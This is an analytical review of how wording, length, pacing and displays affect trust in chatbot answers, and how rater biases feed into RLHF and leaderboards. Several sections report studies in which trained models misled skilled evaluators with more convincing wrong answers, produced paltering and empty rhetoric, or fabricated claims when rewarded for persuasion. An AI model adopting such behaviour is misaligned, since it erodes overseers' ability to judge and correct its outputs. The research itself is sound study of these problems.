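| Wording | Qwen: share right | Llama: share right |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident" or "certainly" | 79.9% of 626 | 70.9% of 1,025 |
| "I believe" or "likely" | 41.7% of 120 | 51.2% of 484 |
| "Not sure" or "possibly" | 28.3% of 99 | 30.0% of 237 |
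| None of these | 58.7% of 1,758 | 61.1% of 712 |

For both models, accuracy fell as the wording became less certain. But two thirds of Qwen's claims contained no words expressing confidence or doubt, and these were right much less often than claims worded as certain. A reader who trusts plain statements as much as openly confident ones would overestimate how often the plain ones are right. Accuracy also differed between models for the same wording. Claims with "I believe" or "likely" were right about half the time from Llama and about two times in five from Qwen.

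### Hedges in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces contain many more expressions of doubt than answers do, and several studies have found more of these expressions in wrong traces than in correct ones. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found this pattern for hedges and words such as "alternatively" and "however". In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), wrong explanations in mathematics had more words like "might" and "could" per hundred words, and more phrases like "I think" and "I realize".

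Much of this may reflect length, since a longer trace has room for more hedges. Althoubi found that for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedges alone separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81. When Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Braun and colleagues counted the distinct uncertainty words in each trace and got scores of 0.56 to 0.63, or 0.52 to 0.59 when they compared only traces of similar length.

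Wang did find that, on the visual puzzles, wrong traces had 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right traces of similar length. That is about one extra hedge every 2,300 characters, which a person reading a single trace could hardly notice. A reader who already knows that a trace is unusually long for the model therefore learns little more by looking for hedges. The user may also see only the final answer, which can be worded without hedges even when the trace is full of "wait" and "maybe".

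## How these cues reach the people who train and check AI systems

Like chatbot users, the people who train and evaluate AI systems judge answers they can't easily check. Developers train models on people's judgments, public leaderboards rank models by them, and professionals decide whether AI output is good enough to use. When one user trusts a confident answer too much, the harm may not spread, but a model may start giving confident answers to everyone if the people who train it make the same mistake.

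### Who the overseers are

Paid raters score or compare answers for a developer or a research team. They usually didn't ask the question and may know little about the subject. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers £0.30 to score the overall quality of two answers, or £0.60 to check two answers for errors. Median pay was just over £13 an hour, or roughly 80 seconds per pair for scoring and less than three minutes for an error check. That time included looking up facts on Wikipedia or Google.

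Voters compare models on public websites such as compar:IA. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, works in much the same way and reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voters choose their own questions, so they may know the subject, and they can take as long as they like. But they gain nothing by checking an answer before they vote. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

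Expert reviewers check output before someone uses it. A programmer might review AI-written code, or a pharmacist might read an answer about painkillers before it reaches a patient. They know the subject and may have good tools, such as software tests, but they often have many items to check.

### How a bias becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers commonly have people choose between pairs of answers. The developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices by scoring each answer. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher.

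The reward models that Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained for *A Long Way to Go* use the standard Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends only on their scores, R:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A)/(exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

The log-odds of preferring A, ln(P/(1 − P)), are then simply R_A − R_B. If raters respond to quality and also give a cue some weight w, each score is quality + w × cue, and

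log-odds = (quality_A − quality_B) + w × (cue_A − cue_B)

When raters' choices depend partly on an answer's quality and partly on a cue such as fluency, a reward model that predicts those choices well will reward both, even though the developer wanted it to measure quality.

Suppose two answers to the painkiller question are equally good but one sounds more confident, and raters choose the confident one 55 percent of the time. The log-odds of that choice are 0.2, so the confident answer scores 0.2 higher. It would still score higher if it were slightly worse, by less than 0.2 on the same scale.

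The last step of training can turn this slight preference into a strong habit. Training maximizes the score minus a penalty, which is λ times a measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its starting point. If training reached the exact maximum, the result would be

odds of the confident version = odds before training × exp(0.2/λ)

Singhal and colleagues normally set λ to 0.04, which makes the last factor about 150. A chatbot that used to write both versions equally often would now write the confident one more than 99 percent of the time. With the stronger penalty they also tried, 0.12, the figure would be 84 percent. Real training usually stops short of the maximum, but the calculation shows how a bias barely visible in raters' choices could become obvious in a model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar argument about raters who favor answers that agree with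 the user.

A reward model can pick up only cues that are in the text, because it normally receives nothing else. It can reward length or confident wording, but its input doesn't include how long raters waited or whether the text appeared gradually on screen. Waiting time and the way text appears can still change which answer wins a comparison, and therefore a model's place on a leaderboard.

### One effect in Elo points

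Leaderboards usually convert log-odds into Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A model 100 points ahead should win 64 percent of votes, according to *RSI Arena* (2026).

On compar:IA, identical texts won 57 percent of decisive votes when they unfolded on screen and 29 percent when they appeared at once. In Elo points, that is

ln(0.57/0.43) − ln(0.29/0.71) = 0.28 + 0.90 = 1.18

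1.18 × 400/ln(10) ≈ 205 points

By comparison, about 120 points separated the first of 13 models from the last in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

The figure of 205 points is only illustrative. Converting win rates into points assumes that the texts met the same opponents in both forms, but the opponents varied. Differences between opponents probably don't explain the drop, which was still about 30 percentage points in *Worth the Wait?* after the researchers accounted for the opposing model and the length of its answer. But an average over many opponents doesn't translate exactly into a difference in ratings. The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that one score can describe each AI model in all its contests, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Arena votes violate this assumption.

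A model would lose close to 200 points only if the site replayed all of its answers and none of its rivals'. If the site replayed every model's answers equally often, the ranking would change much less.

### What raters miss in assertive text

Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers marked the errors in these answers, and the researchers themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

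The crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers. They also misjudged cautious answers, marking more factual errors in them than in ordinary answers. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, probably because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. However, the researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks weren't entirely neutral.

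Other crowdworkers rated overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This alone doesn't show bias, since good answers may also sound more assured. But in an earlier part of the research, factual errors, which are harder to notice than refusals to answer, lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did.

### When the reward is mostly length

Singhal and colleagues examined how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences and compared reward scores before and after training for answers of similar length. On general questions with human ratings, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 percent of the gain in reward remained among answers of similar length. The remaining share was 27 percent for conversations with synthetic preferences and 53 percent for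 technical questions, where the preferences came from users' upvotes.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On the general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's answers 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent after ordinary RLHF. The judges may themselves have favored long answers, and some of the extra length may have been useful.

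Longer answers won only slightly more often in the preference data, yet the reward model's scores for the general questions had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length. When the researchers balanced the data to remove this imbalance, the share of choices the reward model predicted correctly fell from 61.5 percent to 52.6 percent, little better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Skilled evaluators after training

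Training on human feedback might also make wrong answers harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people closer to expert reviewers. They hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, for questions about long passages, and 10 students who knew Python well for programming problems. The students could run the code and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

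| | Evaluators' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward based on earlier evaluations | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, reward based on Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the models were barely better at the tasks, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. Before the training, a wrong argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and the made-up evidence more convincing. Contradictions are among the errors readers notice most easily, so the training seems to have removed a useful warning sign.

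Training for the programming task used tests instead of human ratings. It rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for a problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. After training, wrong programs could pass all the tests an evaluator wrote, and their tangled code was harder to read. Passed tests were therefore a misleading cue, even though most programmers would regard them as evidence that a program works.

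Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems in the training code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). In the passage task, the reward models never received the passage, and the answering model received so little of it that about 87 percent of questions were impossible to answer. The answering model could therefore learn to sound right while hardly learning to answer correctly. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problems.

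Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena-based rewards, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

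The human results are therefore still good evidence that skilled, paid people can be worse at judging persuasive answers, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The flawed training does resemble one real situation, in which neither the model nor the rater has enough information to tell what is right. A rater with no medical training comparing two answers about blood pressure tablets may be close to that situation.

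### Newer reward models

The early studies used models that are now old, and developers have since tried to correct for length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. An older one still favored long answers, but several newer ones gave lower scores to correct solutions of about 480 words than to those of about 170, and sometimes ranked a wrong answer above the long correct one.

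The reward models were still biased against hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at ranking it above wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6 percent. All five also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one, though developers should want the opposite.

Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by finding the direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponds to hedging and removing it from the calculation. Afterwards, the reward models tended to give higher scores to hedges when their ranking of the answers was wrong and to direct answers when it was right. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1 percent.

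Reward models can penalize hedging without favoring the most confident wording. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an earlier finding that reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with words such as "certainly", and gave hedged statements negative scores. Such scores would encourage chatbots to state things flatly, without hedges or emphatic words.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. The training also led to more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, weasel words and paltering (misleading with literally true statements). Weasel words are vague qualifiers, so the training did not simply make the model sound more certain.

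Rewarding persuasion directly has a stronger effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a listener's beliefs. With a stubborn listener, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The listeners were simulated, so the result doesn't show how many people would have believed the fabrications.

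### Overconfidence without raters

Raters are not the only source of overconfident answers. Developers also train models on problems with known solutions, where a program can check the result. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, loses k points for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining to answer. If its chance of being right is p, then

expected reward for answering = p − k × (1 − p)

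If wrong answers carry no penalty (k = 0), even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right is better than declining. If the penalty is 3 points, answering is better only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that reward schemes that favor overconfidence or underconfidence tend to produce it.

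Rewarding models for calibration doesn't necessarily help users tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that before such training, fewer than 5 percent of the models' responses stated a confidence below 50 percent, even though many were wrong. The training reduced overconfidence by bringing average confidence closer to average accuracy, but it did not improve AUROC, which measures how well confidence scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

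*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflated confidence in the models it studied to a small set of internal components. It suggests that later training may have strengthened these components, but does not test how much human ratings contributed.

### Adjusting leaderboards for style

Leaderboards can estimate how strongly voters respond to a cue and subtract its effect. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

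log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ × z

Here β is each model's strength, z measures how the two answers differ in style, and γ is the weight that voters seem to give that difference. For length, z is the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33). Other style features are counts of headings, lists and bold text. The adjusted ranking uses only β, so it compares models as if their answers had the same style.

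Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Arena has shown the adjusted ranking by default since May 2025.

The adjustment does not distinguish between voters liking an answer's length and voters liking something useful that made it long. An answer to the painkiller question that includes a warning about kidneys is longer and better than one that leaves it out. If a model often adds such warnings and they help it win, the adjustment may lower its score more than it should. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem and suggest randomized trials to solve it.

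Cues that nobody has measured also affect the ranking. Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the features it adjusts for, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped in the newly adjusted ranking. Neither the original list of features nor the expanded one includes how confident an answer sounds.

Scale AI also adjusts for loading time, because voters on its leaderboard preferred slower answers. With this adjustment alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh. Scale AI suggests that voters may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. But on compar:IA, answers slowed by busy servers won no more votes than faster ones. The slower answers on Scale AI's leaderboard may have been better because the models had reasoned for longer. If so, the adjustment would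 remove credit for real quality along with any bias.

Even a perfect adjustment for style would not make voters better at spotting errors. If most voters can't tell which painkiller answer is right, a statistical method can learn little from their votes about which one is. The adjustment also changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains on the original votes will still reward the cues.

Developers can also tailor models to voters' preferences. Willison (2025) quotes the Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized a version of Llama 4 "to optimize for human preference". *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that private testing and unequal access to voting data let some developers fit their models to the Arena.

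### Expertise, pay and time

Expertise should help people catch errors of content, since a pharmacist would notice a missing warning that a layperson could not. It is less clear that expertise reduces the weight people give to cues. General education doesn't seem to be enough. About 89 percent of Scale AI's voters have a college degree, and they still preferred longer answers with more formatting, though probably few were experts on the questions they asked.

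In *Search Arena* (2025), three experts reviewed 100 comparisons of answers based on web searches. Leaving out ties, they agreed with the users' votes 68 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Users were not voting at random, but this doesn't show whether the experts' choices were more accurate or less affected by style than the users'.

The evaluators hired by Wen and colleagues had relevant skills and a financial incentive to be right, but their error rates still rose, so skill and pay don't give full protection. They may still help, but the study couldn't test this because it had no comparison group of unskilled evaluators or of evaluators with flat pay.

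Time may have been a larger problem. Evaluators had three minutes to answer a question about a passage of some 5,000 tokens, which takes about 14 minutes to read at a typical speed. They used all three minutes and, even before RLHF, did only slightly better than guessing between the two options. The task is possible with enough time, since the correct answers came from people who had read the passages without a time limit. The programmers had ten minutes. They spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but made more mistakes. Nobody in either task got extra time, so the experiment can't show how much it would have helped.

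Raters' instructions may also matter. When Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers check for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores followed those errors more closely. A checklist can therefore direct attention to accuracy, although the same raters missed errors in assertive text.

### Where the evidence comes from ordinary users

Some cues have been studied directly in overseers. Hosking and colleagues tested assertive wording on paid raters, and the compar:IA results come from arena voters. Wen and colleagues tested skilled reviewers, but RLHF had changed the content, consistency and style of the outputs together, so their results can't isolate the effect of any one cue.

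Much of the rest is extrapolated from studies of ordinary readers. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made these readers more confident without helping them spot errors, and paid raters may well react the same way. Two-sided explanations made ordinary readers more cautious, but a reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs a week might learn to skip the counterarguments. There seems to be no direct test of how waiting times or gradual display affect paid raters or expert reviewers.

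Working conditions could weaken or remove those effects. A rater who opens two complete, stored answers sees no difference in speed between them. An expert who receives a finished report the next morning may not know whether the model took ten seconds or ten hours to write it.

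## Interfaces and signals meant to match trust to accuracy

Designers have tried to help people judge AI answers by adding warnings, pauses, colored text and links to evidence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes appropriate reliance as relying on AI output that helps and not relying on output that doesn't. Researchers often measure the two separately, so a design can look successful when it has only made people more cautious about everything.

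A good design must reduce people's acceptance of wrong answers more than their acceptance of right ones. In signal detection terms, it must raise d′, which measures how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and not just change their general tendency to accept answers.

### Why lower trust is not success

Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 80 are right. One interface shows the answers without warnings, another puts the same warning on every answer, and a third puts the warning mostly on wrong answers.

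| Invented data | Plain answers | Warning on every answer | Warning mostly on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.78 | 1.81 |
| Right decisions | 78 | 68 | 86 |

The warning on every answer lowers trust the most. It keeps people from accepting six wrong answers but leads them to reject 16 more right ones, so they make ten fewer right decisions than with no warning. It is worth using only if accepting a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The selective warning produces the best decisions and hardly changes average trust.

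### Answering first, or waiting

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions because they make people think at the moment of decision. Designers call small, deliberate slowdowns that encourage reflection "positive friction".

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three forcing designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time, gave advice with an explanation. The advice appeared at once in the ordinary versions, but in the forcing versions people had to click a button to see it, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds.

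| Finding the ingredient | No AI | Ordinary advice | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but did not significantly change overall performance. The averages imply that people with forcing also followed the AI slightly less often when it was right, about 67 percent of the time instead of 72. By that rough estimate, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, so forcing may have helped people distinguish the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. The benefit almost disappears in the overall score because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong.

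The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. People tended to catch more of the AI's errors with the interfaces they liked and trusted less, so a company that chooses its designs by user ratings may pick ones that lead people to miss more errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy mental effort. But when the AI was wrong, forcing raised success at finding the right ingredient by similar amounts for people who enjoy effort (from 8 to 29 percent) and for the others (from 9 to 26 percent). The groups differed only when participants also had to choose the best replacement, and the researchers report no direct test of that difference.

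Based on the experiment, forcing seems worth using only where it is likely to improve the decision. Suppose a system is right 80 percent of the time and flags 26 of every 100 answers as doubtful, 10 of which are wrong. If people react as they did in the experiment, forcing on all 100 answers would lead them to accept about three fewer wrong answers, but also four fewer right ones. Forcing on only the 26 doubtful answers would lead them to accept one or two fewer wrong answers and about one fewer right answer, and would interrupt them much less often.

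Later work has moved from single recommendations to longer output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental load. Participants found it more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed, and combining the two exercises brought no further benefit. The reduction in overreliance doesn't rule out that people also became more reluctant to accept good plans.

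### Disclaimers, highlights and missing conclusions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice. They asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans or sweets in photographs of two jars. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. On the logic questions, the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong.

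One group saw the advice unchanged, a second also saw a fixed reminder to verify it, a third saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the conclusion. The table covers logic questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Switched to the AI's answer | When it was right | When it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
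| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Conclusion left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Leaving out the conclusion and highlighting both reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow correct advice less often. Only the reminder significantly improved the study's measure of appropriate reliance, which divides the acceptance rate for correct advice by the rate for wrong advice.

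That ratio can rise just because people become more cautious. In the invented example, it rises from 1.29 to 1.75 when every answer carries a warning, although people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The reminder did better than such a warning, since acceptance of right advice didn't fall.

Still, the result needs replication. It was one of 36 comparisons and had a p-value of 0.04, and the margin of error for a difference in d′ is at least 0.5. It's also unclear how a reminder that was the same for right and wrong advice could help people tell them apart. The reminder might have prompted closer reading, but people spent hardly any more time on the advice.

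Neither the reminder nor the other designs significantly improved appropriate reliance in the jar task. When the advice left the final calculation to the participants, the share who moved at all toward the AI's estimate fell from 91 to 67 percent if the advice was better than their own guess, and from 85 to 57 percent if it wasn't. Almost all of this change came from participants being more cautious about the advice in general, rather than better at telling when it would help.

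Bo and colleagues also found that on the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they made the right choice.

### Why highlighted words can mislead

Highlighting usually relies on the probability that the model gave to each word or part of a word. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, words turned red when this probability was below about 37 percent and pink when it was below about 61 percent. A low probability can mean that the model is uncertain about a fact, or that several wordings would work. In the answer to the man with the painkiller, a model might split the probability between "tablet" and "pill" but give a high probability to a wrong dose, so the highlight would appear on the harmless word.

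Participants did not learn how the software chose the highlights. They rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful than the same advice without highlights.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty on difficult medical questions. A bar showed it for the whole answer, a diagram for each step of the argument, and shades of red for each word. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more, but none of the displays reliably improved the 192 participants' accuracy.

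A better signal might still help. Half of the answers were wrong, and the researchers also balanced the amount of uncertainty, so the displays may have given little indication of which answers were wrong. The word display used the model's probabilities, while the other two used its stated estimates, so the experiment can't separate the effect of how detailed the display was from the effect of how uncertainty was calculated.

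### Comparing repeated answers

Software can also send a model the same question several times and check whether the answers conflict. If the model is making up a date, it may give a different one each time. In *Beyond "Made with AI"*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues generated five answers to each question and used a second model to count how many of the ten possible pairs contradicted each other. If one answer contradicts the other four, and those four are consistent with each other, the count is four out of ten.

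They tested this on 200 questions, and an AI judge marked 41 of the model's answers wrong. Disagreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC reached 0.92 on 50 questions about recent events, but only three of those answers were wrong. The method also can't detect a popular misconception that the model repeats all five times, because the answers look perfectly consistent.

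Earlier work cited in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people were largely sensitive to whether an AI's responses were consistent and less sensitive to whether they were correct. Showing disagreement might therefore work well when a model's errors vary, but give false reassurance when the model repeats the same errors. Zhang, Huang and colleagues did not test how people respond to the disagreement score.

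### Provenance density

They used the score as part of a larger proposal called provenance density, which is meant to show how much evidence supports a text. The software splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and calculates

D = (1 − share of conflicting pairs) × tanh(E/5)

Here E is the total evidence, and tanh keeps the result below 1. Each source's weight is its reputation score (for example, 1 for a university site and 0.1 for Reddit) multiplied by the cube of its match, the share of the claim's distinctive keywords that appear in the search result. The software adds up the weights for each claim, raises each sum to the power 1.2 and then adds the results across claims.

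Despite its name, the score is a total, not a density. An answer with five claims that each have one perfect source scores 0.76, and an answer with ten such claims scores 0.96. A longer answer can therefore score higher without being better supported. Zhang, Huang and colleagues found higher scores for settled knowledge (0.79 on average) than for recent events (0.64), and they interpret this to mean that the score reflects how settled a topic is. But the answers about settled knowledge were also almost twice as long.

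The score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.54, and its evidence part alone had an AUROC of 0.47. A web search can return plenty of support for popular misconceptions.

Instead of these scores, the experiment with 81 people showed a high score beside every true summary and a zero beside every fabricated one. With this display, people rated true summaries 8.08 out of 10 and fabricated ones 3.93, a gap of 4.15 points. With a "Made with AI" label, the gap was 1.66 points. The experiment shows that people will follow a clear signal that is always right. If they followed the real score just as closely, they would often trust the wrong text. The fabricated text with the evidence display was always about matcha, so the topic may have affected its rating.

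### Linking claims to evidence

A more modest approach is to show people the evidence and let them judge. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface that breaks an AI's answer into claims, matches them to passages in scientific papers, and marks unsupported claims and omissions. To compare it with an ordinary interface that links to source passages, they had 26 NASA researchers and engineers use both to edit AI-written drafts about Mars missions.

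| | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

With PaperTrail, trust fell significantly, but reliance did not detectably change. People who trusted the AI more also edited less when they had ordinary links (a correlation of 0.57), but this correlation almost disappeared with PaperTrail (0.06).

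Time pressure is a likely reason. Participants had a guideline of about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and one participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". This is consistent with Lee and See's account, in which trust leads to reliance only as far as circumstances allow.

However, the reliance score measures only how much of the draft's wording people kept, so it can't show whether PaperTrail passed the test. Someone who corrected the only false figure in a draft would score close to 1, and so would someone who changed a single harmless word. People may have made better edits with PaperTrail even if they didn't make more.

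Other ways of displaying evidence have made people more willing to believe answers. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers, some of which had highlights linking the reasoning to facts in the question. The highlights made checking faster and helped students recognize correct answers, but they also tended to make students believe an answer was right.

The same problem appeared among experts. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that AI help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When physicians had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its advice 34 percent of the time without a supporting citation and 77 percent with one. But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, the share who kept their own answer fell from 92 percent without a supporting citation to 35 percent with one. The physicians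 decided for themselves whether a source supported the advice, so those who already found the advice convincing may have been more likely to decide that it did.

### What people question in real conversations

Outside experiments, evidence is useful only if people look at it or ask for it. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7 percent of checkable answers. They distinguish *checking*, such as asking for a source, from *challenging*, such as offering a correction. Their full collection contains 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message.

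When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were slightly more likely to check or challenge it rather than accept it, by about 10 percent for checking and 4 percent for challenging. When users wanted technical help, uncertain answers were followed by more checking but less challenging. Answers that suggested verifying something were followed by about a quarter more checking and challenging. These are only associations, and the features of an answer did little to predict what the user would do next. The topic, the kind of request and the stage of the conversation predicted it slightly better.

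Much of the questioning came from a small share of conversations. In the most skeptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned or disputed at least 71 percent of checkable answers. Users who had just questioned an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, but most of this gap reflects differences between conversations. Within the same conversation, estimates of the gap range from slightly negative to about 8 points. Prompting a user to doubt one answer may therefore do little to make them question later ones.

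The conversations don't show whether the answers users questioned were correct, so they can't be used to judge whether any feature helps users match their trust to accuracy. Checking can also be circular, as when a user asks "Are you sure?" and the reply comes from the same system that may have made the mistake.

### Applying the test to timing

An interface could display every answer at the same readable pace, whether it comes from a busy server, a fast model or a cache. This would remove the differences in pace that made replayed answers lose many votes on compar:IA, even when the words were identical. Where slow answers are more likely to be wrong, it would also remove useful information. Whether this matters depends on how people interpret speed now. Those who take slowness as a sign of care would lose only a misleading impression. The effect of a fixed pace on people's ability to tell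 right answers from wrong ones is untested.

A chatbot could also spare users the wait before they judge an answer. It might work in the background and notify them later, or answer at once and add the result of a reliability check when it is ready. Zhang, Huang and colleagues suggest a background check for their own system, which needs 17 to 26 seconds. This is untested too, and a user may have acted on the answer before the warning arrives.

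Telling users why an answer was slow is a simpler change. "Our servers are busy" and "the model reasoned for longer than usual" would give the man with the painkiller different reasons to wait for the pharmacist. In *Explaining the Wait*, a made-up message raised trust in an instant chatbot, but the experiment did not compare right and wrong answers. No study has tested whether truthful, specific explanations of delays help users match their trust to an answer's accuracy.

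Pauses for reflection have the most support. The 30-second wait was one of three designs that together reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, and slower advice helped people distinguish good algorithms from bad ones in Park and colleagues' experiments. But people don't necessarily use a pause to think. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay in Tan and colleagues' experiment, only five described using it productively, for example to reread the instructions. Tan and colleagues suggest adding a question, such as asking users what they expect the answer to include. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions that prompt people to reason about an AI's answer can help them spot flawed claims, but combining a pause with a question is untested in chatbots.

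### Is an artificial delay deceptive?

Felicia Tan, who led that experiment, told WSN, New York University's student newspaper, that designers who wanted a model to appear more powerful than it is "could just make it slow". Tan and colleagues cite the term "performative deliberation" for timing that imitates mental effort. The argument that such delays are wrong has five premises:

1. The operator holds back an answer that is ready.
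2. Some users conclude from the wait that the system did more work.
3. Their conclusion is false.
4. The operator adds the delay in order to create that impression.
5. It is wrong to create a false impression on purpose when it may affect people's decisions and they haven't agreed to it.

Delaying an answer that is ready is troubling partly because only the operator can easily tell that this has happened. Such delays mislead only some users. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, nearly a third of those who noticed a delay took it as a sign of thinking or processing, but a larger share said it made little or no difference.

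Whether a delayed or gradually displayed answer misleads users depends on what they infer from it. If a server holds a finished answer for ten seconds, a user who thinks the model spent that time reasoning is mistaken. If an interface displays a cached answer at reading pace, a user who thinks a model worked on the text is right, although it did so for an earlier visitor.

A company might slow down text to make it comfortable to read, add a pause so that people think for themselves, or delay an answer to make it seem profound. These delays look the same on the screen but have different purposes, and the argument applies fully only to the last.

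Some designers would defend "benevolent deception", in which a false impression serves the user, and a pause that prevents mistakes might qualify. Tan and colleagues note that the ethics depend partly on whether a truthful alternative exists, and for pauses one often does. During the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, although the AI was simulated and had nothing to process. They could instead have been asked to use the time to work out their own answer. That might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not compare the two messages.

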